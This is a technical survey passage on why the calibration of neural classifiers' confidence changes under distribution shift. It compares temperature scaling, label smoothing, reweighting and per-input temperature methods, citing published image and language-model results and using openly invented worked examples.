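The total $\alpha_0$ represents the amount of evidence. Both (2, 2) and (200, 200) give two classes 50% each, but the 50% estimate is much less certain with (2, 2).

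A small added network takes the model's last hidden layer as input and produces a distribution over a positive scaling factor $A$. The method draws several values of $A$, calculates $\alpha_k = \log(1 + e^{A z_k}) + b_k$ with learned constants $b_k$, and averages the resulting probabilities. Like SNGP, it scales the logits by an amount that depends on the input, but it learns this scaling from a small held-out set instead of deriving it from distance.

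Chun and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on the large language model Llama-3.1-8B, which answered multiple-choice questions. They used the area under the precision-recall curve (maximum 100) to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions, the method scored 97.6 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 97.1. When questions on other subjects were mixed into OpenBookQA, the method scored 91.7 at telling the two sources apart, compared with 89.8 for ordinary fine-tuning.

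The advantages on ImageNet were much larger, but the baselines there were poor. Fine-tuning on the small held-out set cut ordinary accuracy to 46%, while the new method kept it at 80%. The Laplace baseline scored 0.13 at 70% accuracy. Ranking the answers at random would score about 70, so something must have gone wrong with that baseline.

A better comparison is with a single fixed scaling factor, which also preserves accuracy. On ImageNet, the fixed factor was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence. The new method was clearly better at separating them by total evidence $\alpha_0$, and at detecting images from other sources.

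Chun and colleagues didn't report ECE or log loss, so none of this shows that the new probabilities are calibrated. The formula itself gives some reason for concern. For logits of 4, 2 and 0, an ordinary softmax gives a confidence of 0.87. With every $b_k$ equal to 1, the new formula gives 0.51 at $A = 1$ and 0.60 at $A = 3$, and no value of $A$ can raise the confidence above two thirds.

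## Why can calibration on familiar data and on shifted data disagree?

Two of the studies in the previous section left temperature scaling out of their tests on shifted data. But people who use a model often have to keep the temperature they fitted on familiar (in-distribution) data. On shifted data, that temperature can improve calibration, leave it unchanged, or make it worse, depending largely on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident on the familiar data.

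### How a shift moves the signed gap

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so

$$\text{gap on shifted data} = \text{gap on familiar data} + (\text{fall in accuracy} - \text{fall in confidence}).$$

A shift that makes the task harder usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. The term in brackets is then positive, and the gap rises from wherever it began. One likely reason is that training never penalised the model for confident mistakes on kinds of input it didn't see. A blurred photograph of a terrier may still have enough dog-like texture to produce a large logit for the wrong breed. (Not every shift makes the task harder. In the MNLI test in the previous section, the models were more accurate on the mismatched texts.)

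The two models here are invented, and each has a temperature fitted on familiar data. We assume that all the bins in a row are miscalibrated in the same direction, so the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the size of the signed gap.

| Model and data | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap | Confidence after scaling | Gap after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident, familiar | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0 |
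| Underconfident, shifted | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.03 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Overconfident, familiar | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Overconfident, shifted | 0.55 | 0.83 | +0.28 | 0.71 | +0.16 |

The first model's ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.03 under the shift, but its confidence is no better an indicator of whether its answers are correct. The model was underconfident on familiar data, and the shift happened to offset this by lowering accuracy by 0.16 and confidence by only 0.10. A temperature below 1 removes the underconfidence on familiar data, so it no longer offsets the larger fall in accuracy under the shift. On shifted data, the scaled model has an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.03 without scaling.

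Scaling helps the second model on both kinds of data. On the shifted data, it removes 0.12 of the 0.28 gap. It can't remove the rest because the temperature lowers confidence by about the amount that was right for 80% accuracy, and accuracy on the shifted data is only 55%.

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for when scaling does harm. Suppose a model starts with a gap of $-a$ and the shift raises it by $r$, and ignore the small effect of scaling on $r$. The ECE on shifted data is $|r - a|$ without scaling and $r$ with it, so scaling makes calibration worse once $r$ is larger than $a/2$. For a model that starts at −0.09, scaling improves calibration under a mild shift that raises the gap by 0.03, but worsens it under a shift that raises the gap by 0.06. Scaling can't increase the ECE by more than $a$, the underconfidence it removed. If the model starts out overconfident, scaling helps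 whenever the shift raises the gap.

### When only the mix of inputs changes

Calibration can also fail without any input becoming harder. In the earlier two-sensor example, 95% of sensor A's alerts and 55% of sensor B's were real, and recalibration gave every alert a probability of 0.75. That was correct when each sensor supplied half the alerts. If sensor A supplies 20% of the alerts and sensor B 80%, the true rate is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.63.

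| Share from sensor A | True rate | Gap at a reported 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.87 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.63 | +0.12 |

The model is now overconfident by 0.12, although nothing changed within either group and each sensor is as reliable as before. A change in the mix can also lower the gap, as in the first row, whereas blur and noise nearly always raise it.

The size of this error depends on the grouping loss. Let $w$ be the new share of a kind of input divided by its old share, and let $q$ be its true probability. Among inputs that receive the same score, the true rate changes by the covariance of $w$ and $q$, so

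$$|\text{change in the true rate}| \le \text{sd}(w) \times \text{sd}(q) = \text{sd}(w) \times \sqrt{\text{grouping loss}},$$

where sd is the standard deviation under the old mix and the grouping loss is for the single-outcome Brier score. In the example, $w$ is 0.4 for sensor A and 1.6 for sensor B, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The grouping loss was 0.04, and its square root is 0.2. The product is 0.12, which is the whole of the gap.

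Two models can therefore both have an ECE of zero on familiar data but lose very different amounts of calibration when the mix changes. The one with less grouping loss is safer. A model that reported 0.95 for sensor A and 0.55 for sensor B would stay calibrated at any mix of the two, so refinement error matters even if calibration is the only goal.

Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift: the frequencies of the inputs change while the true probabilities for each input stay the same. In label shift, the frequencies of the classes change while the inputs within each class look as they did before. The two call for different corrections. Afrin and Shihab note that correcting for covariate shift by reweighting the old data also requires the old data to contain every kind of input found in the new. A calibration set without any blurred photographs doesn't meet that condition if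 the camera has since gone out of focus. They also warn that when reweighting fails, it doesn't follow that the true probabilities have changed. But those can change too, and if sensor A wears out and its alerts are now real only 70% of the time, counting how many alerts come from each sensor won't reveal it.

### What researchers found in overconfident networks

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the first large comparison of methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 distorted versions of each test set (16 kinds of distortion at five levels). They also trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements and simulated shift by replacing some of its input categories with random ones. The table gives the median and then the upper quartile of ECE over the shifted versions.

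| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

The image results look like the overconfident model above. A temperature fitted on clean images helped on distorted ones but left a lot of error, especially on the worst quarter of the distortions. Scaling made the ad-click network worse, however. The signed gap would explain this if the network began slightly underconfident, which is plausible because it saw each of its 37 million examples only once and had little chance to overfit. This is a guess, since Ovadia and colleagues don't report the fitted temperature.

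They concluded that methods which account for epistemic uncertainty clearly outperform temperature scaling as the shift grows, and that ensembles do best overall. This is still the strongest evidence for the uncertainty-aware side of the dispute. But they didn't fit a temperature to the ensembles or the dropout networks. Averaging several predictions lowers confidence, so an ensemble starts out less confident relative to its accuracy, which could explain part of its advantage under shift.

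On ImageNet, the median Brier score was 0.733 for the ordinary network, 0.726 with temperature scaling and 0.667 for the ensemble. Removing a calibration gap of 0.07 would improve the score by roughly 0.01, so most of the ensemble's lead over temperature scaling probably came from better predictions rather than better calibration. Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in single CIFAR-10 networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration at medium and high levels of shift. Abe and colleagues later matched an ensemble with one wider network, which fits poorly with that finding, though their shifted images were newly collected photographs rather than distorted ones.

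*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) provided the early evidence for Transformers that classify text. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa (a version of BERT with more pretraining) on three tasks and, for each task, also tested them on a harder dataset from another source. In the hardest shift, models trained on SWAG, where they choose the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence, were tested on HellaSWAG, whose wrong answers are much more misleading. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82% to 42%, and BERT's from 79% to 34%.

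| Model | ECE on SWAG | ECE on HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.025 | 0.126 |
| BERT with temperature scaling | 0.009 | 0.128 |
| BERT trained with label smoothing | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| RoBERTa | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| RoBERTa with temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.112 |
| RoBERTa trained with label smoothing | 0.088 | 0.021 |

For BERT, the order on SWAG is exactly reversed on HellaSWAG, and for RoBERTa it is nearly reversed. Temperature scaling did little on HellaSWAG because the temperature was fitted on SWAG, where BERT's best value was 0.99, while its best value on HellaSWAG was 3.61. The shift from SNLI to MNLI is milder. BERT's best temperatures there were 1.20 and 1.41, and applying the SNLI temperature to MNLI cut its ECE from 0.070 to 0.036.

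Desai and Durrett recommend label smoothing for data from a new source. It probably worked on HellaSWAG because it made the models underconfident on SWAG, and a very large fall in accuracy then brought the gap back towards zero. Where the shift was milder it could backfire. On MNLI, RoBERTa's ECE was 0.045 with label smoothing, 0.036 without it, and 0.015 with ordinary training and temperature scaling. (They also applied temperature scaling to the label-smoothed models, but it *raised* RoBERTa's ECE on SWAG from 0.088 to 0.114. A well-fitted temperature should do the opposite, so something may have gone wrong with the fit, perhaps the use of smoothed labels as targets.)

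A year later, newer models seemed less overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use convolutions, were more accurate and better calibrated than most older networks, and their calibration worsened more slowly as the images became more distorted. Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE) than smaller ones on clean images but a lower one under heavy distortion.

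Unlike the other families, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent had lower ECE as the distortion increased. Minderer and colleagues found that these models were underconfident on clean images, and that after temperature scaling their ECE went up with distortion, as it did for the other families. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was also the only family in the study trained with label smoothing, so they tested its effect by training the same network with different amounts of it. Before temperature scaling, the amount that gave the lowest ECE depended on how distorted the test images were. After scaling, the network trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of distortion.

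That result undercuts the advice from Desai and Durrett. Using label smoothing amounts to guessing in advance how large the shift will be. The model looks robust if the guess is right, but is worse calibrated than a temperature-scaled model if it's wrong. Someone who knows the new data will be much harder could get a similar effect by raising the temperature by hand.

### Six models and 97 shifted versions of ImageNet

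The pattern that was unusual in 2021 had become common by 2025. Hekler and colleagues compared three older image models (ResNet, a vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). BEiT and EVA are Transformers, while ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from them. They tested all six on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 97 shifted versions. Of these, 95 came from ImageNet-C. The other two were ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, natural photographs selected because an earlier network got them wrong.

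On ordinary photographs, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the older vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the vision Transformer, so ConvNeXt was the better calibrated of the two after scaling.

Shift had opposite effects on the calibration of the older and newer models. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. As the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe, accuracy fell for all models, but ECE rose for the older ones and fell for the newer ones. Hekler and colleagues explain that the newer models were underconfident to begin with, and the shift towards overconfidence partly cancelled this.

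Recalibration removed that cushion. It helped the newer models on ordinary photographs and at the two mildest levels of corruption, but the benefit shrank quickly at higher levels. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. The other three methods tested, including isotonic regression, also left EVA worse calibrated at those levels than no recalibration did. The more flexible methods were the best on ordinary photographs but lost that lead as the corruption grew.

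We can test the rough rule from earlier on ConvNeXt. Its gap began at about −0.09, so scaling should help as long as the shift raises the gap by less than about 0.045. On ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE changed by at most 0.037, and scaling helped ConvNeXt. On ImageNet-A, a far harder test, scaling did harm. Scaling worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2, which would follow if EVA started out less underconfident than ConvNeXt or if its gap rose faster.

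The newer models are still more robust, though. Their gap started lower, but it also rose less. ConvNeXt was still underconfident even under severe shifts, whereas the older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. After every model was recalibrated, which removes the newer models' initial advantage, they still had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for practical use, and suggest that the choice of model may matter more than the choice of recalibration method. That seems right for data like ImageNet.

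The results were different on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, the older vision Transformer and ResNet on breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. The two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet, were better calibrated than the two Transformers on all four datasets. They also corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, some specific to the clinic, such as adding black corners or writing. On the corrupted images, the older pattern returned, and ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.

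Hekler and colleagues infer that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet comes from training on huge numbers of similar images, not from the design of the networks. There may also be a simpler reason. Fine-tuning on a new dataset gives a model a new starting gap, and if the fine-tuned models were no longer underconfident on clean skin images, underconfidence could not offset the rise. Either explanation could hold, because the paper doesn't give the signs of the gaps on the medical data. Either way, a team that fine-tunes a well-known model should measure the gap again afterwards, since it may differ even in sign from the published ImageNet figures.

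### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of satellite and aerial images, tests the most severe shifts of any of these studies. The researchers trained only a linear output layer on top of each of 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from ordinary photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The researchers fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. All results are averages over four datasets.

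On clean images, the satellite and general encoders performed practically the same, with accuracies of 0.847 and 0.839 and ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. Under level 3 cloud, average accuracy across all encoders fell to 0.34, and nearly every encoder was overconfident. The ECE was 0.400 for the satellite encoders and 0.241 for the general ones. Temperature scaling did not improve average calibration, with ECEs of 0.403 and 0.251 after scaling.

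Scaling had large effects on individual encoders, but these mostly cancel out in the averages. At this level of cloud, it raised the ECE of ten encoders and lowered that of six.

| Encoder | ECE on clean images | ECE under cloud, level 3 | Change from temperature scaling under cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny (general) | 0.064 | 0.09 | +0.069 |
| Prithvi-v2 (satellite) | 0.062 | 0.59 | −0.066 |
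| ViT-L/16 (general) | 0.020 | 0.21 | +0.007 |

Swin-Tiny and Prithvi-v2 have almost the same ECE on clean images, the two highest among encoders that had any training. But they must have been wrong in opposite directions, which the ECE on clean images alone can't show. If scaling makes an encoder more overconfident under cloud, the temperature must have raised its confidence, so the encoder was underconfident on the calibration images. Swin-Tiny fits this pattern. For Prithvi-v2, the temperature lowered confidence, which helped but still left an ECE above 0.5.

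Lehmann and colleagues also investigated why confidence falls so little. They compared how each encoder's vectors were arranged for clean and for corrupted images, on a scale where 1 means the arrangement is the same. The satellite encoders scored about 0.82 and the general ones 0.61. If cloud hardly changes the vectors, it hardly changes the logits either, and confidence stays where it was. Encoders whose vectors changed less also tended to have a larger increase in ECE. The correlation was positive in all 15 combinations of corruption and level, but its median was only 0.39, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable vectors but fewer confident mistakes than any other. The two groups of encoders also differ in size and design, so the researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis.

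An ensemble of five output layers reduced the error somewhat at level 3, but most of it remained. The ensemble was weak because all five members shared an encoder. If the encoder maps a cloudy field to the vector of some other, familiar scene, the members will tend to make similar predictions. Ovadia and colleagues found a similar result for methods that model uncertainty only in the last layer. On distorted ImageNet photographs, last-layer variational inference had a median ECE of 0.106, no better than the ordinary network's 0.102.

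Replacing the linear output layer with a Gaussian process did more, roughly halving the ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. But on clean images its ECE was about 0.108, three times the linear layer's 0.036. Label smoothing has the same trade-off, possibly for the same reason. The Gaussian process may simply give lower confidence to everything, which would make its confidence too low on clean images but closer to its accuracy under cloud. If so, a linear layer with a deliberately high temperature might do as well with much less effort. Lehmann and colleagues didn't test that or fit a temperature to the Gaussian process, so it isn't clear whether the Gaussian process responded to the cloud or was only less confident throughout.

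Shift also damaged the ranking of answers by confidence, which a system that abstains relies on. Lehmann and colleagues measured this with the excess area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking with the same number of errors. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under cloud at level 3. Part of the rise comes from the larger number of errors. At those accuracies, ranking the answers at random would give up to about 0.15 on clean images and 0.37 under cloud. Confidence therefore still ranked answers better than chance under cloud, but much less well than on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstaining can't avoid the confident mistakes. They are clearly right at the highest levels of corruption, where declining the least confident tenth of the images no longer improved accuracy.

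### When a ranking on familiar data carries over

Engineers usually choose between models or calibration methods by their results on in-distribution data, but studies seem to disagree about whether that choice holds up under shift. Ovadia and colleagues found that better calibration on familiar data does not usually mean better calibration on shifted data, while Minderer and colleagues found that it does. In the second study, a model that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet generally kept that position on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys.

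The two studies compared different things. Ovadia and colleagues compared methods applied to the same network, where much of the difference on familiar data is a difference in the starting gap. As the invented models show, the starting gap is a poor predictor of how far the gap will rise. Minderer and colleagues compared whole families of models, from AlexNet (2012) to the largest vision Transformers. These models differ greatly in accuracy, which was strongly correlated with calibration on the shifted images. They also examined results after temperature scaling, which puts every model's starting gap near zero.

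Lehmann and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau between the encoders' ECEs on clean images and under cloud at level 3 was 0.07, which means the encoder with the lower ECE on clean images also had the lower ECE under cloud in about 54% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. For accuracy, tau was 0.39, with about 70% of pairs in the same order. Clean accuracy predicted the encoders' ranking by ECE under cloud somewhat better (tau = 0.27) than clean ECE did.

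The 0.07 is limited evidence for two reasons. The clean ECEs all lay between 0.020 and 0.064, and three of the four test sets had only about a thousand images, so some of the clean ranking was due to chance. The ranking also used ECE from before temperature scaling, which mixes overconfident and underconfident encoders. This is most likely why Swin-Tiny came last on clean images and first under cloud. Ranking the encoders after scaling would be more informative, but scaling further shrinks the differences on clean images, so that ranking might not transfer any better.

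Models that differ a lot in accuracy don't always rank the same way on calibration. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2023) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. The models were trained on daytime images from European cities and tested on streets in India and on scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Newer models, including several Transformers, kept far more of their accuracy under these shifts than older ones, but they weren't clearly better calibrated. Relative to the best model's results on familiar images, the error rate on bad-weather images roughly doubled for the newer models and tripled for the older ones, while ECE rose by about 40 times for all of them. The factor of 40 exaggerates the problem because the best ECE on familiar images was very small. Temperature scaling improved every model's calibration, but ECE remained well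 above its familiar level on the shifted images.

A ranking on familiar data is therefore most trustworthy when the models differ widely in accuracy, each has a fitted temperature, and the shift is mild. It is least trustworthy for choosing among methods that mainly raise or lower confidence, such as label smoothing. Results at one level of a shift are a better guide to another level than results on familiar data are. In the satellite study, the ECE rankings under cloud at levels 3 and 5 had a tau of 0.72. Rankings carry over less well between kinds of shift. Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated encoder under cloud from level 2 upwards, but ranked in the middle of the 16 under motion blur.

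## Can recalibration be made to hold when the data change?

An engineer can recalibrate best with labelled examples of the new data. With a hundred, the engineer can estimate accuracy to within about five percentage points, which is enough to notice an error like the one the satellite models had under heavy cloud. A few hundred are enough to fit a new temperature. If the engineer has only unlabelled examples, or no new data at all, recalibration can work only if some assumption about the change is true.

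### Reweighting the calibration set

Under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, the old calibration set contains the right information in the wrong proportions. The engineer can correct this by weighting each old example by how much more common inputs like it have become:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}, \qquad E_{\text{old}}[w(X)\,L(X,Y)] = E_{\text{new}}[L(X,Y)].$$

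The second equation means that the weighted loss on the old data has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on the new data, so a temperature that minimises one should also minimise the other.

In the two-sensor example, sensor A's share of the alerts fell from 50% to 20%, so its weight is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and sensor B's is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted share of real alerts is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.63, which is the true rate after the change. For photographs the densities are unknown, but a classifier trained to tell new inputs from old ones can estimate the ratio of new to old density. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives an input a probability $g$ of being new, the weight is $g/(1-g)$. Neither the weights nor the weighted average requires labels for the new data.

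Reweighting fails if the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Once sensor A wears out and only 70% of its alerts are real, the true rate is 0.58, but reweighting still gives 0.63.

Reweighting also fails if the calibration set lacks a kind of input found in the new data, and its estimates are noisy if the set has only a few examples of that kind. Suppose a kind of input makes up 1% of a calibration set of 1,000 and 90% of the new data. The ten examples of that kind then get a weight of 90 each, and the rest get about 0.1 each. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is about 12, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 12 equally weighted examples.

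### Judging how hard the new data are

A less demanding use of unlabelled data is to estimate how much harder the task has become. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, argue that the right correction depends on how often the model is wrong. They fit one calibrator on the ordinary calibration set and another on a hard subset, which contains all the model's mistakes and one correct answer for every ten mistakes. If the model got 1,000 of 5,000 images wrong, the hard subset would contain those 1,000 images and 100 that it got right.

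The method then blends the two calibrators according to the model's mean confidence on the new, unlabelled data. For temperature scaling,

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{mean confidence on new data}}{\text{mean confidence on calibration data}}, \qquad \frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}.$$

If mean confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.68, $\alpha$ is 0.8. With an easy temperature of 1.25 and a hard one of 10, the blended temperature is 1.52. On familiar data $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the correction hardly changes. Zou and colleagues report that this method generally improved three existing calibration methods on shifted data without making them worse on in-distribution data.

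The method's weakness is that it relies on confidence falling when accuracy does. If confidence falls too little, as it did for the satellite images under cloud, $\alpha$ stays too close to 1, and the method treats a very hard dataset as a fairly easy one.

### No guarantee without new data

Without data from the new source, no method can guarantee calibration. Suppose a model is used on a kind of image that its calibration set doesn't contain, and its accuracy on these images could be either 90% or 30%. The calibration set is the same in both cases, so any method fitted on it produces the same mean confidence, which will be off by at least 0.30 in one of them.

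Methods for recalibrating a model when the data may change have to assume something about the change, and they usually assume that the new data will be harder. One simple method adds unrelated images, such as close-ups of fabric or bark, to the calibration set. Every prediction on these images counts as a mistake, so the fitted temperature rises.

As a simplified example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 calibration photographs right, and 100 unrelated images are added to the set. Accuracy over the whole set is 82%. If the new temperature lowers mean confidence to the same level, and the unrelated images average 0.60, then the ordinary photographs average 0.84, and the model is underconfident on them by 0.06.

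| Data | Signed gap, ordinary calibration set | Signed gap, unrelated images added |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | −0.06 |
| Mild shift, raising the gap by 0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Severe shift, raising the gap by 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The unrelated images help under the severe shift and hurt in the other two rows. With temperature scaling, they can change only one number, so the model doesn't learn to recognise shifted inputs. They make it underconfident in advance, much as label smoothing does.

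### Energy-based temperatures

A more ambitious approach gives each input its own temperature, so that confidence falls on strange inputs and stays put on familiar ones. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, base it on the overall size of the logits:

$$s(x) = \log \sum_k \exp(z_k).$$

The score is the negative of a quantity called the free energy, which gives the method its name. Logits of (4, 2, 0) give a score of 4.14. Training with log loss tends to produce high scores on familiar inputs, and in the experiments the score fell along with accuracy as images became more corrupted.

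The engineer first fits an ordinary temperature $T_0$, then computes the scores for a calibration set that includes some unrelated images. One normal curve, $P_{\text{right}}$, describes the scores of the correct predictions, and another, $P_{\text{wrong}}$, describes those of the mistakes. The temperature for a new input is

$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(s(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(s(x)),$$

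where the engineer chooses $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to minimise the squared error of the probabilities. To take invented numbers, let $T_0$ be 1.5, both $\theta$s be 5, and the two curves have means of 12 and 6 and a standard deviation of 3.

| Score | 12 | 6 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.93 | 2.07 | 1.59 |

An input whose score is typical of correct predictions gets a low temperature, and one whose score is typical of mistakes gets a high one. But the most unusual of the three inputs, with a score of 0, gets a temperature close to the ordinary 1.5, because both curves are nearly flat at that score.

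Kim and Kwon averaged the expected calibration error (ECE) over clean images and five levels of corruption. These are their results for the network DenseNet-201.

| Dataset | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.228 | 0.112 | 0.059 |
| ImageNet | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't fair, because only the energy-based method had unrelated images to fit on. Its advantage could come from those images instead of the energy score. They tested this in their own experiments, described below.

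### Distance from the training data

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, look inside the network. Their density-aware calibration compares a new input with the training examples at several layers. At layer $l$, it finds the distance $s_l$ from the input's vector to the $k$-th closest training vector (the 50th for CIFAR-10), and sets the temperature to

$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l s_l.$$

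The engineer fits the weights $w_l$ on the ordinary calibration set and keeps them non-negative, so a greater distance can never raise confidence. Suppose there is one layer, with $w_0 = 1$ and $w_1 = 2$, and two inputs each have two logits that differ by 4. The input at a distance of 0.3 gets a temperature of 1.6 and a confidence of 0.92, while the input at a distance of 0.9 gets a temperature of 2.8 and a confidence of 0.81. A standard method such as temperature scaling then recalibrates the result.

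Adding distances to temperature scaling lowered its average ECE across clean and corrupted images for all twelve networks that Tomani and colleagues tested, by between 0.0002 and 0.05. For their vision Transformer, temperature scaling alone raised the ECE from 0.038 to 0.042, and adding distances brought it back to 0.038, so the two steps together gave no improvement. In tests by Kim and Kwon, adding distances to the energy-based method helped on corrupted CIFAR-100 but hurt on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

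The method assumes that error rises with distance in the same way far from the training data as it does nearby. The calibration set contains only familiar inputs, so the weights reflect how error rises with distance among those. The method also requires the network to place unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones. If the last layers give a cloudy field almost the same vector as a clear one, only the earlier layers can show that the input is unfamiliar.

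### Past the limit on recalibration

Density-aware calibration isn't subject to the limit that applies to functions of a model's outputs. In the two-sensor example, the best such function replaced every 0.9 with 0.75. If the hidden layers register which sensor raised the alert, the temperature can depend on it. A temperature of 0.75 for sensor A turns 0.9 into 0.95, and one of about 11 for sensor B turns it into 0.55. These are the true probabilities, so the grouping loss disappears. (Temperatures can't always do this. If only 30% of sensor B's alerts were real, no positive temperature could push the probability below 0.5.)

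Hidden layers can contain such information, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues found on ImageNet-R.

Density-aware calibration is a post-hoc method, but it resembles SNGP, a built-in one, because both set each input's temperature by its distance from the training data. They differ in that SNGP trains the network to preserve distances, whereas density-aware calibration uses a network that is already trained.

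Several other methods also predict a temperature for each input, but not all of them get past the limit.

| Method | What the temperature depends on | Extra requirement | Can it separate inputs with equal probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | gap between the top two logits | none | no |
| Energy-based | overall size of the logits | unrelated images | sometimes |
| Density-aware | distances in the hidden layers | stored training vectors | yes |
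| Multi-domain | last hidden layer | labelled data from several sources | yes |
| Calibration Attention | last hidden layer | training the network with it | yes |

The energy-based method is a borderline case because its score depends on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removes. For example, logits of (4, 2, 0) and (14, 12, 10) give identical probabilities but scores of 4.14 and 14.14.

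*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (SMART) uses a 49-parameter network to turn the gap between the top two logits into a temperature. The gap is a reasonable signal because it limits which temperatures could be right. If a ten-class model has a gap of 4 and the right confidence is 0.8, the temperature must lie between 1.12 and 2.89. But the gap equals $\log(p_1/p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the top two probabilities, so SMART is a function of the model's outputs and can't reduce refinement error.

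Its tests on shifted data included ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, on which a vision Transformer's ECE was 0.166 without recalibration, 0.058 with temperature scaling and 0.010 with SMART. The calibrators were most likely fitted on labelled drawings, so these figures probably don't show how well recalibration works on unknown data. Temperature scaling also cut ResNet-50's ECE on the drawings from 0.223 to 0.021. ResNet-50's ECE on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 0.037, so a temperature fitted on those would have been much too close to 1 to have such an effect. The paper says that SMART can get worse in "zero-shot" settings, which presumably means those without labels for the shifted data.

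Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* that their method needs labelled data from several sources. Their example is a model used at twenty hospitals and about to be introduced at another. They fit a separate temperature for each source, then fit a linear regression that predicts the source's temperature from each example's last hidden vector. They use this regression to predict a temperature for each new input.

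Yu and colleagues fitted the method on four experiments with microscope images of cells and tested it on 14 others. ResNet-50's ECE on the new experiments was 0.262 without recalibration, 0.138 with a single temperature and 0.053 with predicted temperatures. For a vision Transformer on corrupted ImageNet photographs, predicted temperatures barely improved on a single temperature, lowering ECE from 0.040 to 0.039. Yu and colleagues expect the method to work when the new source resembles one of the old ones or a mixture of them, which is a milder form of the coverage condition.

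In *Calibration Attention*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained the temperature and the Transformer together. A small added network computed a temperature from the final vector of the token that represents the whole image, and the training loss adjusted both networks. On CIFAR-100, they compared three Transformers with and without the added network under seven training losses. With a fitted temperature also applied, the added network lowered the ECE in 17 of the 21 comparisons.

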